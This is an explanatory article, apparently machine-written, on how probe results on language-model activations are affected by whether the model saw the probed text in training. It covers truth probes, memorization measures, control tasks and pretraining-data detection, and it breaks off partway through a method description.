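# How Probe Results Depend on Whether a Language Model Saw the Input in Training

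## What a probe measures and the two senses of "held out"

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes a text. Researchers use probes to find out what information those numbers carry. For example, a probe might separate true statements from false ones, or nouns from verbs. Probes are among the most common tools for studying what language models represent, and some researchers also use them to detect behaviour that a model's output does not reveal.

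Language models are trained on enormous collections of text, which may include sentences from a probe's test set, either word for word or in paraphrase. The same probe can score differently depending on whether the training data contained the exact sentence, a paraphrase, or neither. A high score on text from the training data may reflect recall rather than the general skill the researcher hoped to find.

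### Activations and layers

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. At every token position it holds a long vector of numbers, and it revises that vector in a series of steps, the layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write one step as

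$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ stands for the vectors after layer $\ell$. Attention, written Attn, moves information between token positions, and adding its output to the vectors gives $h'_\ell$. The MLP, a small neural network, then transforms each position of $h'_\ell$ separately. Each layer adds to the vectors it receives, so information from early layers can persist into late ones. An activation is one of these vectors, at one layer and one token position.

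The sentence "The city of Paris is in France." has eight tokens if each word and the full stop count as one. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model, has 32 layers and computes one activation, a vector of 4,096 numbers, for each token at each layer. That makes 256 activations for this sentence, or about a million numbers.

### Training a truth probe

The Paris sentence comes from a set of statements that Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built from a single template, "The city of [city] is in [country]", with true and false versions. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, used the same statements to train truth probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and three other models. They fed each statement to the model and kept only the activation at the final full stop, because attention lets that position draw on the whole sentence.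 They subtracted the average activation of the training set, $\mu$, and fitted a logistic regression:

$$p(\text{true} \mid h) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h-\mu)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The probe multiplies each of the 4,096 numbers by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum to a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights $w$ so that, as far as the data allow, true statements get probabilities near 1 and false ones get probabilities near 0. The language model does not change. Since $w$ is a direction in the space of activations, researchers often call it a "truth direction".

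Researchers test a probe on statements they did not use to fit it. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), for example, trained its probes on 80 per cent of the statements and tested them on the other 20 per cent. Researchers usually fit and test a probe at every layer, because the result depends on depth. Poulis and colleagues' probes separated true from false almost perfectly for simple city statements from layer 4 onwards, but equations such as "37 + 15 = 52" became separable only at much later layers. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which studied probes that pick out errors, scored every layer by cross-validation (five rounds, each testing on a different fifth of the data) and kept the best one. The highest of several dozen scores is partly luck, so the best layer's score tends to be slightly too high unless fresh data confirm it.

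### Reading the score

The usual metric is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). It is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher probe score than a randomly chosen false one.

$$\text{AUC} = \Pr\big[s(x^{+}) > s(x^{-})\big]$$

Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2. They form six pairs of one true and one false statement, and the true one scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUC depends only on how the statements are ranked, so it can be computed without choosing a cut-off between "true" and "false".

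An AUC far below 0.5 means that the ranking is reversed. Poulis and colleagues found this with probes at layers 4 to 10 that were trained on plain city statements. When the probes were applied to negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the AUC fell to about 0. The probes had learned something that correlates with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones. One possibility is the close association between a city's name and its country's.

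So a high AUC shows that the activations carry enough information to recover the labels on that data. As Barez and colleagues stress, it does not show whether the model uses the information when it produces its output, or whether the probe has found the property itself or only a correlate. For truth probes, the obvious correlate is how predictable the text is. Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.85 between the truth of city statements and the log-probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to them. For negated city statements the correlation was −0.63, since "France" is still the model's most likely continuation of "The city of Paris is not in". To check that they were not simply measuring probability, they trained some probes on plain and negated statements together and built a further set of non-factual text with likely and unlikely endings. Predictability matters for exposure because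 a model predicts text well when it has seen that text many times.

### Held out from the probe, held out from the model

In machine learning, "held out" normally describes data that a classifier did not train on. The phrase is ambiguous in a probing experiment, which involves two trained systems, the probe and the language model. A statement held out from the probe's training data may still have appeared in the language model's. The researcher controls what the probe trains on, but the language model was trained earlier, often on text that nobody outside the developer can inspect.

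| | The model saw the statement in training | The statement was absent from the model's training data |
|---|---|---|
| **The probe trained on it** | A high score shows only that the probe fitted its own examples. | The same. Novelty to the model adds nothing, because the probe had the answer. |
| **Held out from the probe** | The probe's direction carries over to new statements, but recall or predictability may be what it tracks. | The direction carries over to text the model cannot be reciting. Cues in the wording remain possible. |

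The top row is not very informative because linear probes fit their training items so easily. One of Marks and Tegmark's datasets has 354 statements. With 4,096 numbers per activation, a linear probe can fit practically any assignment of true and false labels to those statements, even a random one. Researchers therefore test probes on items that weren't used to train them.

Statements about well-known cities almost certainly belong in the lower left cell, and a model can be exposed to them in several ways. Its training data may contain the exact sentence, an encyclopaedia entry with the same fact, or the published file of labelled statements. Marks and Tegmark put their datasets online, so any model whose data was collected later may have been trained on them. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026), a study of contamination (the leakage of test items into training data), gives a similar list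 for benchmarks: the item verbatim, a paraphrase, the source document without the question, and later discussion of the benchmark. These forms of exposure inflate scores by different mechanisms and to different degrees.

A second problem in this cell is that exposure may correlate with the label. People write "Paris is in France" far more often than "Paris is in Japan". If most true statements in the probe's dataset appeared in the language model's training data and most false ones did not, a direction that encodes "seen before" will also separate true from false. Splitting the statements between probe training and probe testing does not prevent this, because both parts have the same imbalance.

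A high score is most informative in the lower right cell, but a low score there is hard to interpret. If nothing in a model's training data bears on a claim about a later event, the model cannot represent whether the claim is true. Even a good truth direction would then fail, because the information is missing. Arithmetic partly avoids this problem, because an equation like "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13" may well be absent from the training data, but the model can still compute whether it is true.

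### Exposure, memorization and familiarity

The phrase "the model has seen this" can mean three different things. Exposure means that the text was in the training data, one or more times. Memorization means that the trained model can reproduce the text, or predicts it much better, because it trained on it. Familiarity is how closely an input resembles the training data in wording, subject or style, whether or not the input itself was there. A model may train on a passage once and retain nothing specific from it, which is exposure without memorization.

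Researchers mostly use two definitions of memorization. The first, extractable memorization, rests on a completion test. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, count a string as extractable if the training data contain it after some opening of *k* tokens and the model, given that opening and always choosing its most probable next token, produces the string exactly. If the data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with those digits, the number is extractable with four words of context. (The same authors mention an older score called "exposure", which applies to specially crafted training strings. It measures memorization and has nothing to do with exposure in the plain sense.)

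Carlini and colleagues ran the test on the GPT-Neo models, whose training corpus is public, and asked for exact continuations of 50 tokens. Extraction increased with the size of the model, the number of copies of the text in the data, and the length of the opening. The 6-billion-parameter model completed 33 per cent of the test sequences when given an opening of 50 tokens and 65 per cent when given 450. The sample deliberately over-represented repeated text, and they estimated that the model had memorized at least 1 per cent of the whole training set. A failed completion is weak evidence that the model never saw the text, because the model might have completed it from a longer opening.

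A model can also complete a sequence that it hasn't memorized. GPT-2, which was trained on a different corpus, completed about 6 per cent of the same sequences, against 40 per cent for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Those 6 per cent were mostly number series, repetitions and stock phrases. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) gives the example of a model that continues "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe", a common placeholder name that a model could produce without having read that sentence. The paper compares the probability of an ending after its own opening with its probability after other openings drawn from the training data. On the largest OPT and Llama models tested, 55 to 90 per cent of the sequences that a completion test would label memorized were consistent with common text. The exact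 share depends on the threshold.

The second definition, counterfactual memorization, deals with common text by asking what would have happened without the document. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it for a text $x$ as

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\big[M(A(S), x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\big[M(A(S), x)\big]$$

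where $S$ is a random part of the training data, $A(S)$ is the model that results from training on it, and $M$ is how well that model predicts $x$, here the share of tokens it gets right. The first term averages over models that trained on $x$ and the second over models that did not. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models for each of three corpora, every one on a random quarter of the documents. A press release in capital letters scored 0.65: models that had trained on it got 65 percentage points more of its tokens right. A stock-market notice from a template scored 0.04, because the many near-copies of it taught the other models just as well. Very hard texts also scored low, since even models that had trained on them predicted them badly. The models went through their data 60 times, far more often than large models normally do, so the sizes of these scores do not carry over to large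 models.

The method requires retraining the model hundreds of times, which nobody does with a large commercial model to settle the status of one paragraph. *TRAP* (2026) describes an estimate that needs only two models, trained with the same recipe on complementary halves of the data. The estimate is right on average, but noisy when it comes from a single pair.

For familiarity the standard yardstick is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

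$$\text{PPL}(u) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i \mid u_{<i})\right)$$

Perplexity is 10 if the model gives each token of a text a probability of one tenth, and 2 if it gives each token a probability of one half, so lower values mean more predictable text. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) used perplexity as a stand-in for distance from the training data, which nobody can search for most models. On OLMo, whose training corpus is public, the paper found that a statement's perplexity tracked how often its word sequences occur in the corpus. This supports using perplexity to measure how familiar a text is to a model, but not to test whether the model saw it in training. A new article that follows the Wikipedia template for small places in Virginia would have low perplexity even though no model had trained on it.

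Completion tests have the opposite weakness, because they depend on exact wording. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *MemLens*, chose mathematics problems whose answers Qwen2.5-7B reproduced exactly, so a completion test flagged all of them. After rewording, the test flagged 16.7 per cent, although the model's training had not changed.

### When the probe does the memorizing

Work on controls for probes began with a different worry, that the probe itself might learn the task from its training examples and that its score would then say little about the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison they invented a control task. They drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary, from the same 45 tags, and gave that tag to every occurrence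 of the word. No linguistic knowledge helps with such labels. A probe can only recognise the word and remember its tag. They then defined

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe reached 97.2 per cent on the real tags and 71.2 on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. The two were about equally accurate on the real tags, but the larger one could memorise almost any labelling. Cutting its hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by a tenth of a point. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0 with a linear probe). An equivalent control for the truth probe would give each city a random "true" or "false" label and repeat it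 wherever the city appears.

Two papers objected to the measure within a year. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) pointed out that real words are ambiguous ("love" can be a noun or a verb) whereas a control word always has one tag, so the control task is best solved by pure memorization and hardly resembles language. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposed a replacement that scores the probe's accuracy and complexity together, so a property counts as better encoded when a simpler probe can extract it.

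*Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (Charles University, 2020) kept the real labels and compared words instead. It split the probe's training sentences at random into two halves and trained the probe on one. Words that occurred only in that half were "seen", and words that occurred only in the other half were "unseen". Because the split was random, the two groups were comparable, unlike in an ordinary test set, where the unseen words are the rare ones. Any gap in accuracy between the groups therefore measures what the probe memorized. The paper applied this method to part-of-speech probes on a Czech-to-English translation model, testing both its static word vectors, which are the same in every sentence, and its contextual output, which varies with the sentence.

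| Representation | Probe | Seen–unseen gap, 50 training sentences | Gap, 30,000 training sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static word vectors | Linear | 24.1 points | 5.4 points |
| Static word vectors | One hidden layer | 21.8 points | 4.1 points |
| Contextual output | Linear | 3.3 points | 0.0 points |
| Contextual output | One hidden layer | 4.4 points | 1.6 points |

A linear probe on contextual activations, trained on plenty of data, showed no measurable memorization. This is reassuring for truth probes, which usually have this form, though they often train on far fewer examples. The comparison excludes frequent words because they appear in both halves, so the figures mainly describe rarer words.

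Control tasks remain in use. Barez and colleagues list them among the standards for probing work, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies selectivity to AUC by subtracting the AUC of probes trained on shuffled labels. Garg's *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) goes further and places each score between a floor, which simple features of the input already reach, and a ceiling, the most that the full input allows. In one experiment, small models had to pool the results of several studies. When the type of data changed, the probe's score ($R^2$, the share of variance it explained) fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe still recovered about four fifths of the available range. A lower score on unusual inputs can therefore mean that the inputs carry less information, even if the model represents them just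 as well.

Neither the control task nor the seen–unseen comparison can detect whether the model saw the input in training. Hewitt and Liang made up their random tags, so the model never saw them, but the control task uses the same sentences as the real task. If ELMo had been trained on all of those sentences, its activations would reflect that in both tasks, and subtracting one accuracy from the other would not isolate the effect. In the Prague study, "unseen" means unseen by the probe. The translation model's vocabulary consisted of the 25,000 most frequent words in its own training data, so that data included every word in either group that the model could represent individually.

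A test for exposure has to compare texts the model saw in training with texts it did not. Two such sets usually differ in other ways too, and a probe will use any difference that separates them, a problem the older controls did not have. Braun therefore asks for a blind baseline in addition to the random-label control. This baseline is the best classifier one can build from the texts alone.

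## Whether memorized passages leave a mark that a probe can read

To test whether memorization shows in a model's activations, researchers need passages the model has memorized and passages it has not. Models also assign high probability to common text, so high probability alone does not show that a passage was memorized. Potts points out in *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (2026) that memorization also comes in kinds and degrees. Someone who knows the first ten digits of pi has probably learned them by rote, but someone who knows a rhyming song may have memorized only a few cues and can work out much of the rest. Language models are so good at filling in the rest that they can seem to have memorized a text when they have not.

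### Memorized text and common text

Tiwari and colleagues turn their comparison between an ending's own opening and other openings into a test with two conditions. For an opening $p$ and an ending $s$, they count the pair as memorized if

$$P(s\mid p) > m \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{P(s\mid p)}{P(s)} > n$$

The first condition is that the model must be reasonably likely to produce the ending. In the second, $P(s)$ is the ending's average probability after 5,000 random openings, so the ratio measures how much the right opening raises that probability. For each model, Tiwari and colleagues set $n$ to the average ratio for easily predicted endings. The ratio was only 3.0 for the phrase "special prosecutor Leon Jaworski" but 3,358 for "misguided members of the Autonomie Club".

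This test attributes 55 to 90 per cent of apparently memorized sequences to common text, with the highest share for short endings, which were four-token names of people, places and organisations. But even among sequences that occur only once in the Pile, a large public training corpus, about 40 per cent failed the test. Tiwari and colleagues' method of choosing $n$ does not guarantee any particular false-positive rate. As a check, they retrained a small model without each of 50 sequences in turn. The ratio had a correlation of 0.71 with counterfactual memorization, so it ranks sequences in roughly the right order but cannot replace retraining.

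Another way to set the threshold is to use text that the model cannot have memorized. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, gave OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and of 5,000 similar passages from entries dated after its cutoff. The model completed the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.5 per cent of the seen passages and 1.8 per cent of the unseen ones. So about 24 per cent of the exact matches on seen passages would be expected even without memorization. When the model had to complete 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 per cent, and the one supposedly unseen passage it completed was in the training data. Long exact matches are therefore much better evidence of memorization than short ones.

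The same comparison also reveals memorization that a completion test would miss. Cooper and colleagues scored *The Da Vinci Code* with Llama 3.1 70B and compared it with a later book by the same author. About 68 per cent of the older book was in passages with a higher probability than anything in the newer one, excluding the newer book's quotations of earlier text. Yet the model would be likely to reproduce only 12 per cent of the older book word for word within 100,000 attempts. A probe that detected memorization in activations could be useful for the many other high-probability passages, which the model has stored but will almost never recite.

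Measures of memorization can give different results even for strings that researchers planted themselves. Fan, Zhuang and Li (2026), in *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts*, taught a model 20 secret codes and then fine-tuned it on unrelated data. ("Probe" in the title means a measure of the model's output, not a classifier of activations.) In one case the average loss over the first 20 tokens hardly changed, while the share of codes that the model reproduced exactly fell from 100 to 88 per cent. Fine-tuning had damaged the model's recall of a token just after those 20.

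### Guessing and recall

A model can reproduce some text exactly with little memorization, because the opening makes most of the ending predictable. In *Guess or Recall?* (AAAI 2026), Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier separated such cases from the rest. They took 64-token sequences from the Pile, the dataset used to train the open Pythia models. Given the first half of each sequence, a Pythia model had reproduced the second half exactly. They classed a sequence as a guess if its ending continued a template or a numbered series, or overlapped heavily with the opening. One example is drawing code in which each line repeats the last with the numbers raised by one. They classed everything else as recall, such as a passage from a news article with 783 copies in the training data.

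Dentan and colleagues then tested whether this division matches anything inside the model. They trained convolutional networks, classifiers common in image recognition, on the model's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. The networks sorted sequences into guess, recall and unmemorized, and the F1 score (a combination of precision and completeness) was at least 89 per cent for every class. With an older four-way scheme, which divided memorized text partly by its number of copies in the training data, the worst class reached only 64.7 per cent. More copies make memorization more likely, but they did not seem to produce a different kind of memorization.

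In Pythia-12B, which has 36 layers, the evidence for guessing was strongest in the lower layers and peaked at layer 6, where tokens in the ending attended to matching parts of the opening. The evidence for recall was concentrated in the top layers and peaked at the last layer, where each token attended mainly to the few tokens just before it. For unmemorized text, the middle layers mattered most.

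The evidence for these locations is indirect, because Dentan and colleagues worked out which attention weights their classifiers relied on but did not switch any layers off to see whether recitation stopped. They also studied only Pythia models and left out the MLPs. The result for guessing is partly guaranteed by the setup, since a program could pick out most guesses by comparing the opening with the ending, without looking inside the model. The separation of recall from unmemorized text is more interesting, and the classifiers confused the two only about 4 per cent of the time in each direction. But heavily copied news stories and licences differ from ordinary text in other ways, which a classifier could also use.

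Memorization is also uneven within a passage. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (Zhang, Shang and Li, 2026) compares each token's log-probability under a model with its log-probability under a reference model that had less exposure to the text. If the training data contain "Alice's phone number is 555-0142", both models predict "is" easily, and only the digits show a large difference. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the tenth of tokens with the largest differences accounted for 30 to 89 per cent of the total. In one test, scores from a pair of Pythia-2.8B models predicted which tokens Pythia-6.9B would improve on most after training on the text, with an AUC of 0.95. The model's confidence alone did no better than chance (0.48). A probe that reads only one token per passage may therefore miss most of the signal.

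### An early probe with 99.9 per cent accuracy

*Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models* (Slonski, 2024) describes a probe that seemed to detect memorization almost perfectly. Slonski began with 100 texts that Pythia-1B predicted with great confidence, including famous speeches, Bible passages and licences, and paired each with an unmemorized text of similar style and length. Slonski then labelled 10,000 tokens by hand and looked for single neurons whose values differed between the groups. One neuron in layer 10 separated the two groups with 99 per cent accuracy.

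To get more training data, Slonski labelled tokens using the activation of another neuron in layer 10. The model processed about 400 million tokens of general text, and Slonski counted tokens as memorized wherever the neuron's activation stayed within its "memorized" range for at least ten tokens in a row. He used the same rule in reverse to label unmemorized tokens. This produced a million tokens of each kind, and probes trained on them reached 99.9 per cent accuracy on further tokens from the same collection.

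That test was easy because the probes only had to reproduce a label that came from a neuron in the same model, and the ten-token rule had already removed most borderline cases. The memorized tokens also came mostly from books, speeches, licences and disclaimers, while the unmemorized ones could come from anywhere. As Slonski warned, a probe could do well by recognising the kind of text, and might then fail to tell a memorized poem from an unmemorized one.

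Slonski therefore ran a second test, on a curated set in which both groups came from the same kinds of text, and accuracy stayed near 100 per cent. This is better evidence, but it may not be independent, because Slonski also calls the hand-labelled texts "curated". If the two sets are the same, the test reused the texts used to find the neurons.

Further experiments showed that the probe responded to more than the passage itself. Placing five memorized speeches before an unmemorized one raised the unmemorized speech's score at layer 9 from 0.2 to 52 out of 100, although the model's predictions hardly changed. Introducing a text as a passage from the Bible raised its score at layer 5 from 14 to 58. Slonski also examined 1,000 sequences that the probe flagged although the model predicted them badly. Most were templates with a few variable words, but 18 per cent were stock phrases such as "Click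 here to..." and short disclaimers. Slonski did not consider these truly memorized, so the probe was evidently responding in part to familiarity.

### Testing a probe on a passage it has never seen

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, designed a stricter test. A probe can always tell one memorized passage from one control by their words, so they tested whether a probe trained on several such pairs would recognise a new memorized passage. The procedure has five steps.

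1. Collect passages that the model predicts well. The pool for Pythia-70M, a very small model, included the MIT, Apache and BSD licences, two standard snippets of Python and the placeholder text "Lorem ipsum".
2. Write a control for each passage, with similar length and style but different wording. The MIT licence begins "Permission is hereby granted", and its control begins "Permission is explicitly denied, under all conditions".
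3. Write a second control in other words again. For the MIT licence it begins "Authorization is hereby withheld, universally and permanently".
4. Put each of 24 neutral openings in front of every text, run the model, and record the activation at the last token in every layer.
5. Leave out one passage and its control, train a logistic regression on the remaining pairs, and test it on the 24 versions of each text left out. Repeat until every passage has had its turn, then average the accuracies.

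High accuracy could still mean that original texts and rewritten ones are easy to tell apart for reasons unrelated to memory. To estimate how easily a probe separates two similar texts when the model has memorized neither, Rupa and Andy repeated the procedure with the first controls against the second. They subtracted the second accuracy from the first at each layer $d$:

$$g_d = \text{accuracy}_{\text{memorized vs control}}(d) - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control vs control}}(d)$$

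At the last layer of Pythia-70M, for example, the probe was right 99.2 per cent of the time on memorized passages and their controls, and 45.5 per cent of the time on pairs of controls, a gap of 53.7 percentage points. About 4.5 points of that gap arise because accuracy on the pairs of controls happened to fall below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. At the first layer the gap was only 11.6 points.

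| Model | Parameters | Memorized passages | Mean gap over layers | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 70 million | 8 | +0.347 | +0.537 (layer 6) |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | 7 | +0.191 | +0.449 (layer 21) |
| Mistral-7B | 7.2 billion | 5 | +0.297 | +0.471 (layer 11) |

The gap was positive in all three models. It changed little with size in the Pythia family, where a fixed pool of seven passages gave mean gaps between +0.274 and +0.334 for models from 70 million to 1 billion parameters. In the middle layers of the larger models, probes separated two unmemorized rewordings about 70 per cent of the time on GPT-2 Medium and 80 per cent on Mistral-7B. Without this control comparison, all of that separation would have been counted as memorization.

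### How much of the gap comes from memorization

The most damaging evidence comes from Rupa and Andy's own control. They applied the procedure to a Pythia-70M network with random weights, which could not have memorized anything. Its mean gap was +0.188, nearly three fifths of the trained network's +0.323 on the same seven passages. Random layers still pass on information about the words in a text, and that was evidently enough for some of what a probe learned from one pair of texts to carry over to the next.

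| Network | Passages | Mean gap | Largest gap | Gap at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 8 | +0.347 | +0.537 (layer 6) | +0.537 |
| Trained | 7 | +0.323 | +0.643 (layer 4) | +0.241 |
| Untrained | 7 | +0.188 | +0.327 (layer 1) | −0.042 |

Rupa and Andy reply that the gap appears in different layers of the two networks. In the untrained network it peaks at the first layer and is gone by the last, whereas in the trained one it is largest at a deeper layer. They therefore base their argument on the deeper layers. This is reasonable, but the results at those layers are sensitive to the choice of passages. The pools in the first two rows of the table differ by one item, the line that opens many Python scripts. Leaving it out moved the peak from layer 6 to layer 4 and cut the gap at the last layer by more than half.

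That sensitivity is to be expected with such small pools. The 24 neutral openings multiply the number of test items, but the 24 items made from the MIT licence all use the same passage. On GPT-2 Medium, resampling the openings gave a 95 per cent interval of 0.184 to 0.203 for the mean gap, while leaving out one passage at a time gave mean gaps from 0.095 to 0.250. The second range is a better guide to how much the result might change with other texts, and encouragingly, it stays above zero. Four of the seven passages in that pool are licences, and the other three are each a different kind of text.

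The MIT licence grants permission, and both of its rewritten controls refuse it. If the controls for the other licences follow the same pattern, a probe could separate originals from rewrites by whether they grant or refuse permission. Subtracting the comparison between controls would not remove this difference, because both sides of that comparison refuse permission. Rewording also makes text less predictable, and Rupa and Andy selected for that difference. On Pythia-70M, the memorized passages needed an average log-probability above −2.0 per token, and the controls in the seven-passage pool needed one below −3.0. The −2.0 threshold is lenient, since it corresponds to a perplexity of 7.4, and the BSD licence only just passed it.

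Two further controls tested whether wording explained the results. Rupa and Andy applied the GPT-2 Medium probe to 19 other legal passages that the model had not memorized. At layer 21 it classified 15 per cent of them as memorized, compared with 94 per cent when they used the word vectors that enter the first layer. So by layer 21 the probe was not simply detecting legal language. In the other control, 12 memorized and unmemorized continuations for Pythia-70M shared the same opening and had matching vocabulary. Accuracy on continuations left out of training was between 59 and 73 per cent across the layers, which is above chance but far below the 99 per cent reached in the main experiment.

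Rupa and Andy's largest test involved no rewriting. They sampled 4,000 documents from the Pile, which Pythia trained on, and ranked them by how many tokens Pythia-70M predicted correctly as its first choice. The top 30, with 98 per cent of tokens correct, became the memorized group. The controls were low-ranking documents from the same parts of the Pile, with 35 per cent correct. The gap peaked at +0.413, at layer 3, and stayed between +0.362 and +0.459 whichever passage they left out, which made it much steadier than the results from the small pools.

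Both groups in this test came from the training data, so the probe cannot have been detecting exposure. At most it separates text that the model memorized from text that it saw but did not memorize. It may not even do that, because 28 of the 30 memorized documents are from GitHub, and a model can often predict code from its opening without having memorized it. An earlier study traced memorization to the lower layers, but Dentan and colleagues suspected that it had mostly detected guessing, because more than half of its samples were code. The ranking does not distinguish documents that the model has stored from documents that repeat themselves, since the model can get 98 per cent of tokens right on either.

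The best evidence that memorizing a text changes activations comes from a toy experiment in the same paper. Rupa and Andy trained a small four-layer network until it learned a fixed continuation for each of nine openings, with nine other openings as controls. A second network of the same design trained on all 18 openings but saw a new random continuation every time, so it had nothing fixed to memorize. In the first network, the probe perfectly identified memorized openings that had been left out of the probe's training. In the second, its best accuracy was 66 per cent, and its accuracy at the last layer was 53 per cent. The texts were the same for both networks, so wording cannot explain the difference. The probe may still have been detecting something simpler than memory, such as the network's confidence in its predictions.

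### Removing the direction, and planted strings

If a probe's direction carried the memorized text, removing it should stop the model from reciting. Rupa and Andy tried this on Pythia-70M at layer 4, where the gap for the seven passages was largest. They subtracted from each activation $h$ its component along the probe's direction $\hat{w}$, a vector of length 1:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

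The gap at that layer fell from +0.643 to +0.161, but the model still recited the memorized passages. Their average log-probability fell by between 0.053 and 0.116 per token, so even at the largest drop a typical token kept about 89 per cent of its former probability. The gap also partly recovered by layer 6, which suggests that later layers rebuild the information from what remains.

Rupa and Andy conclude that the model represents whether a passage is memorized separately from the mechanism that produces the text. Their result is equally consistent with the probe tracking a feature that memorized passages happen to share, such as their wording, but that is not needed to recite them. In Slonski's earlier experiment, by contrast, subtracting the probe's direction made memorized sequences as hard to predict as unmemorized ones and left other text unaffected. But Slonski had searched across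 layers and activation types for intervention strengths that would produce exactly this effect, while Rupa and Andy removed one direction at one layer. The two experiments also used different models and probes, so they do not settle whether the model needs the probe's direction to recite memorized text.

Rupa and Andy also tested whether their probe recognises strings that a model has learned outside pretraining. They fine-tuned Pythia-70M on a target string until the model predicted it with near certainty, then applied the probe they had trained on licences and other naturally memorized passages. The probe scored 0.500 on the planted string, which is chance, at every layer except one, where it scored 0.521. This counts against the probe detecting memorization in general. It also makes it less likely that the probe detects predictability, because few strings could have been more predictable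 to the model. The result fits better with the probe detecting a feature common to widely copied public text, although fine-tuning may also store text differently from pretraining.

Planting more strings did not help. Rupa and Andy inserted five secrets at once and trained probes on four to recognise the fifth. Accuracy was 51 per cent, below the 68 per cent reached in the comparison between unmemorized decoys. The model had learned all five strings, but they shared no mark that a linear probe could find. Many tests of methods for removing memorized text rely on planted secrets, because researchers then know exactly what the model learned. At least in a model this small, probe results for such secrets are a poor guide to passages that the model memorized in pretraining.

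## Probing text from before and after the training cutoff

Rupa and Andy compared famous passages with rewritten versions, or documents a model had memorized with others it had merely seen. To detect exposure itself, researchers need ordinary text from both inside and outside the model's training data. The easiest unseen text to collect is anything written after the training cutoff, the date when the developer stopped gathering data. New articles appear every day, and researchers need to know only the cutoff date, not the contents of the training data, which most developers keep private.

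A training cutoff is an inexact boundary between text a model saw and text it did not. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that a cutoff marks only the newest text in the collection. If a model has a cutoff of April 2023 but its developer last copied a news site in 2022, the model would have seen none of that site's articles from early 2023. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its training data may include text from after the official cutoff. Researchers can exclude text from the months or years around the cutoff, but a wider gap makes the earlier and later texts less alike.

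### Three changes in one pair of sentences

WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark of this kind, consists of snippets from Wikipedia pages about events. The "seen" snippets date from before 2017 and the "unseen" ones from 2023 or later. This six-year gap makes the benchmark suitable for models trained in between, such as Pythia, whose training data (the Pile) include Wikipedia and end in 2020. One of the older snippets describes Hurricane Ana as "the second tropical cyclone in 2014 to threaten" Hawaii with a direct hit, and one of the newer ones is about "a Chinese-operated high-altitude balloon" over North America in early 2023.

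The first change is whether Pythia trained on the exact wording. It probably did for the hurricane sentence, and it cannot have for the balloon sentence. A test for exposure is meant to detect only this difference.

The facts are also new to Pythia, because nothing in its training data mentions the balloon. In contrast, Pythia may have trained on many other reports of Hurricane Ana, so it could easily predict even a reworded sentence about the storm. A fresh sentence about Ana written in 2023 would be new to Pythia only in its wording.

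Topics and vocabulary also differ between the two periods. The balloon sentence contains the year 2023, and other texts from that year share names and subjects that were rare or unknown before. Anyone could tell which of the two sentences is later without using a model. An invented sentence about a minor storm in 2014 would lack these clues, although both its wording and its "facts" would be new to Pythia.

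### A probe trained on artificial exposure

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection*, looked for exposure in a model's activations. A probe needs labelled examples of seen and unseen text, and they assumed that they had no access to the training data. They therefore created the exposure themselves:

1. Collect 100 or 200 texts that the target model has not trained on. Liu and colleagues used either text published after the model's release or text that ChatGPT wrote in imitation of the benchmark.
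2. Choose half of these texts at random and fine-tune a copy of the target model on them, in a single batch, for two passes. The result is the proxy model.
3. Put every text into a template that ends "Is the above statement correct? Answer:" and record the proxy model's activation at the last token, in one layer.
4. Train a logistic regression to tell the half used for fine-tuning from the other half.
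5. Feed the benchmark texts to the original target model and apply the probe to its activations.

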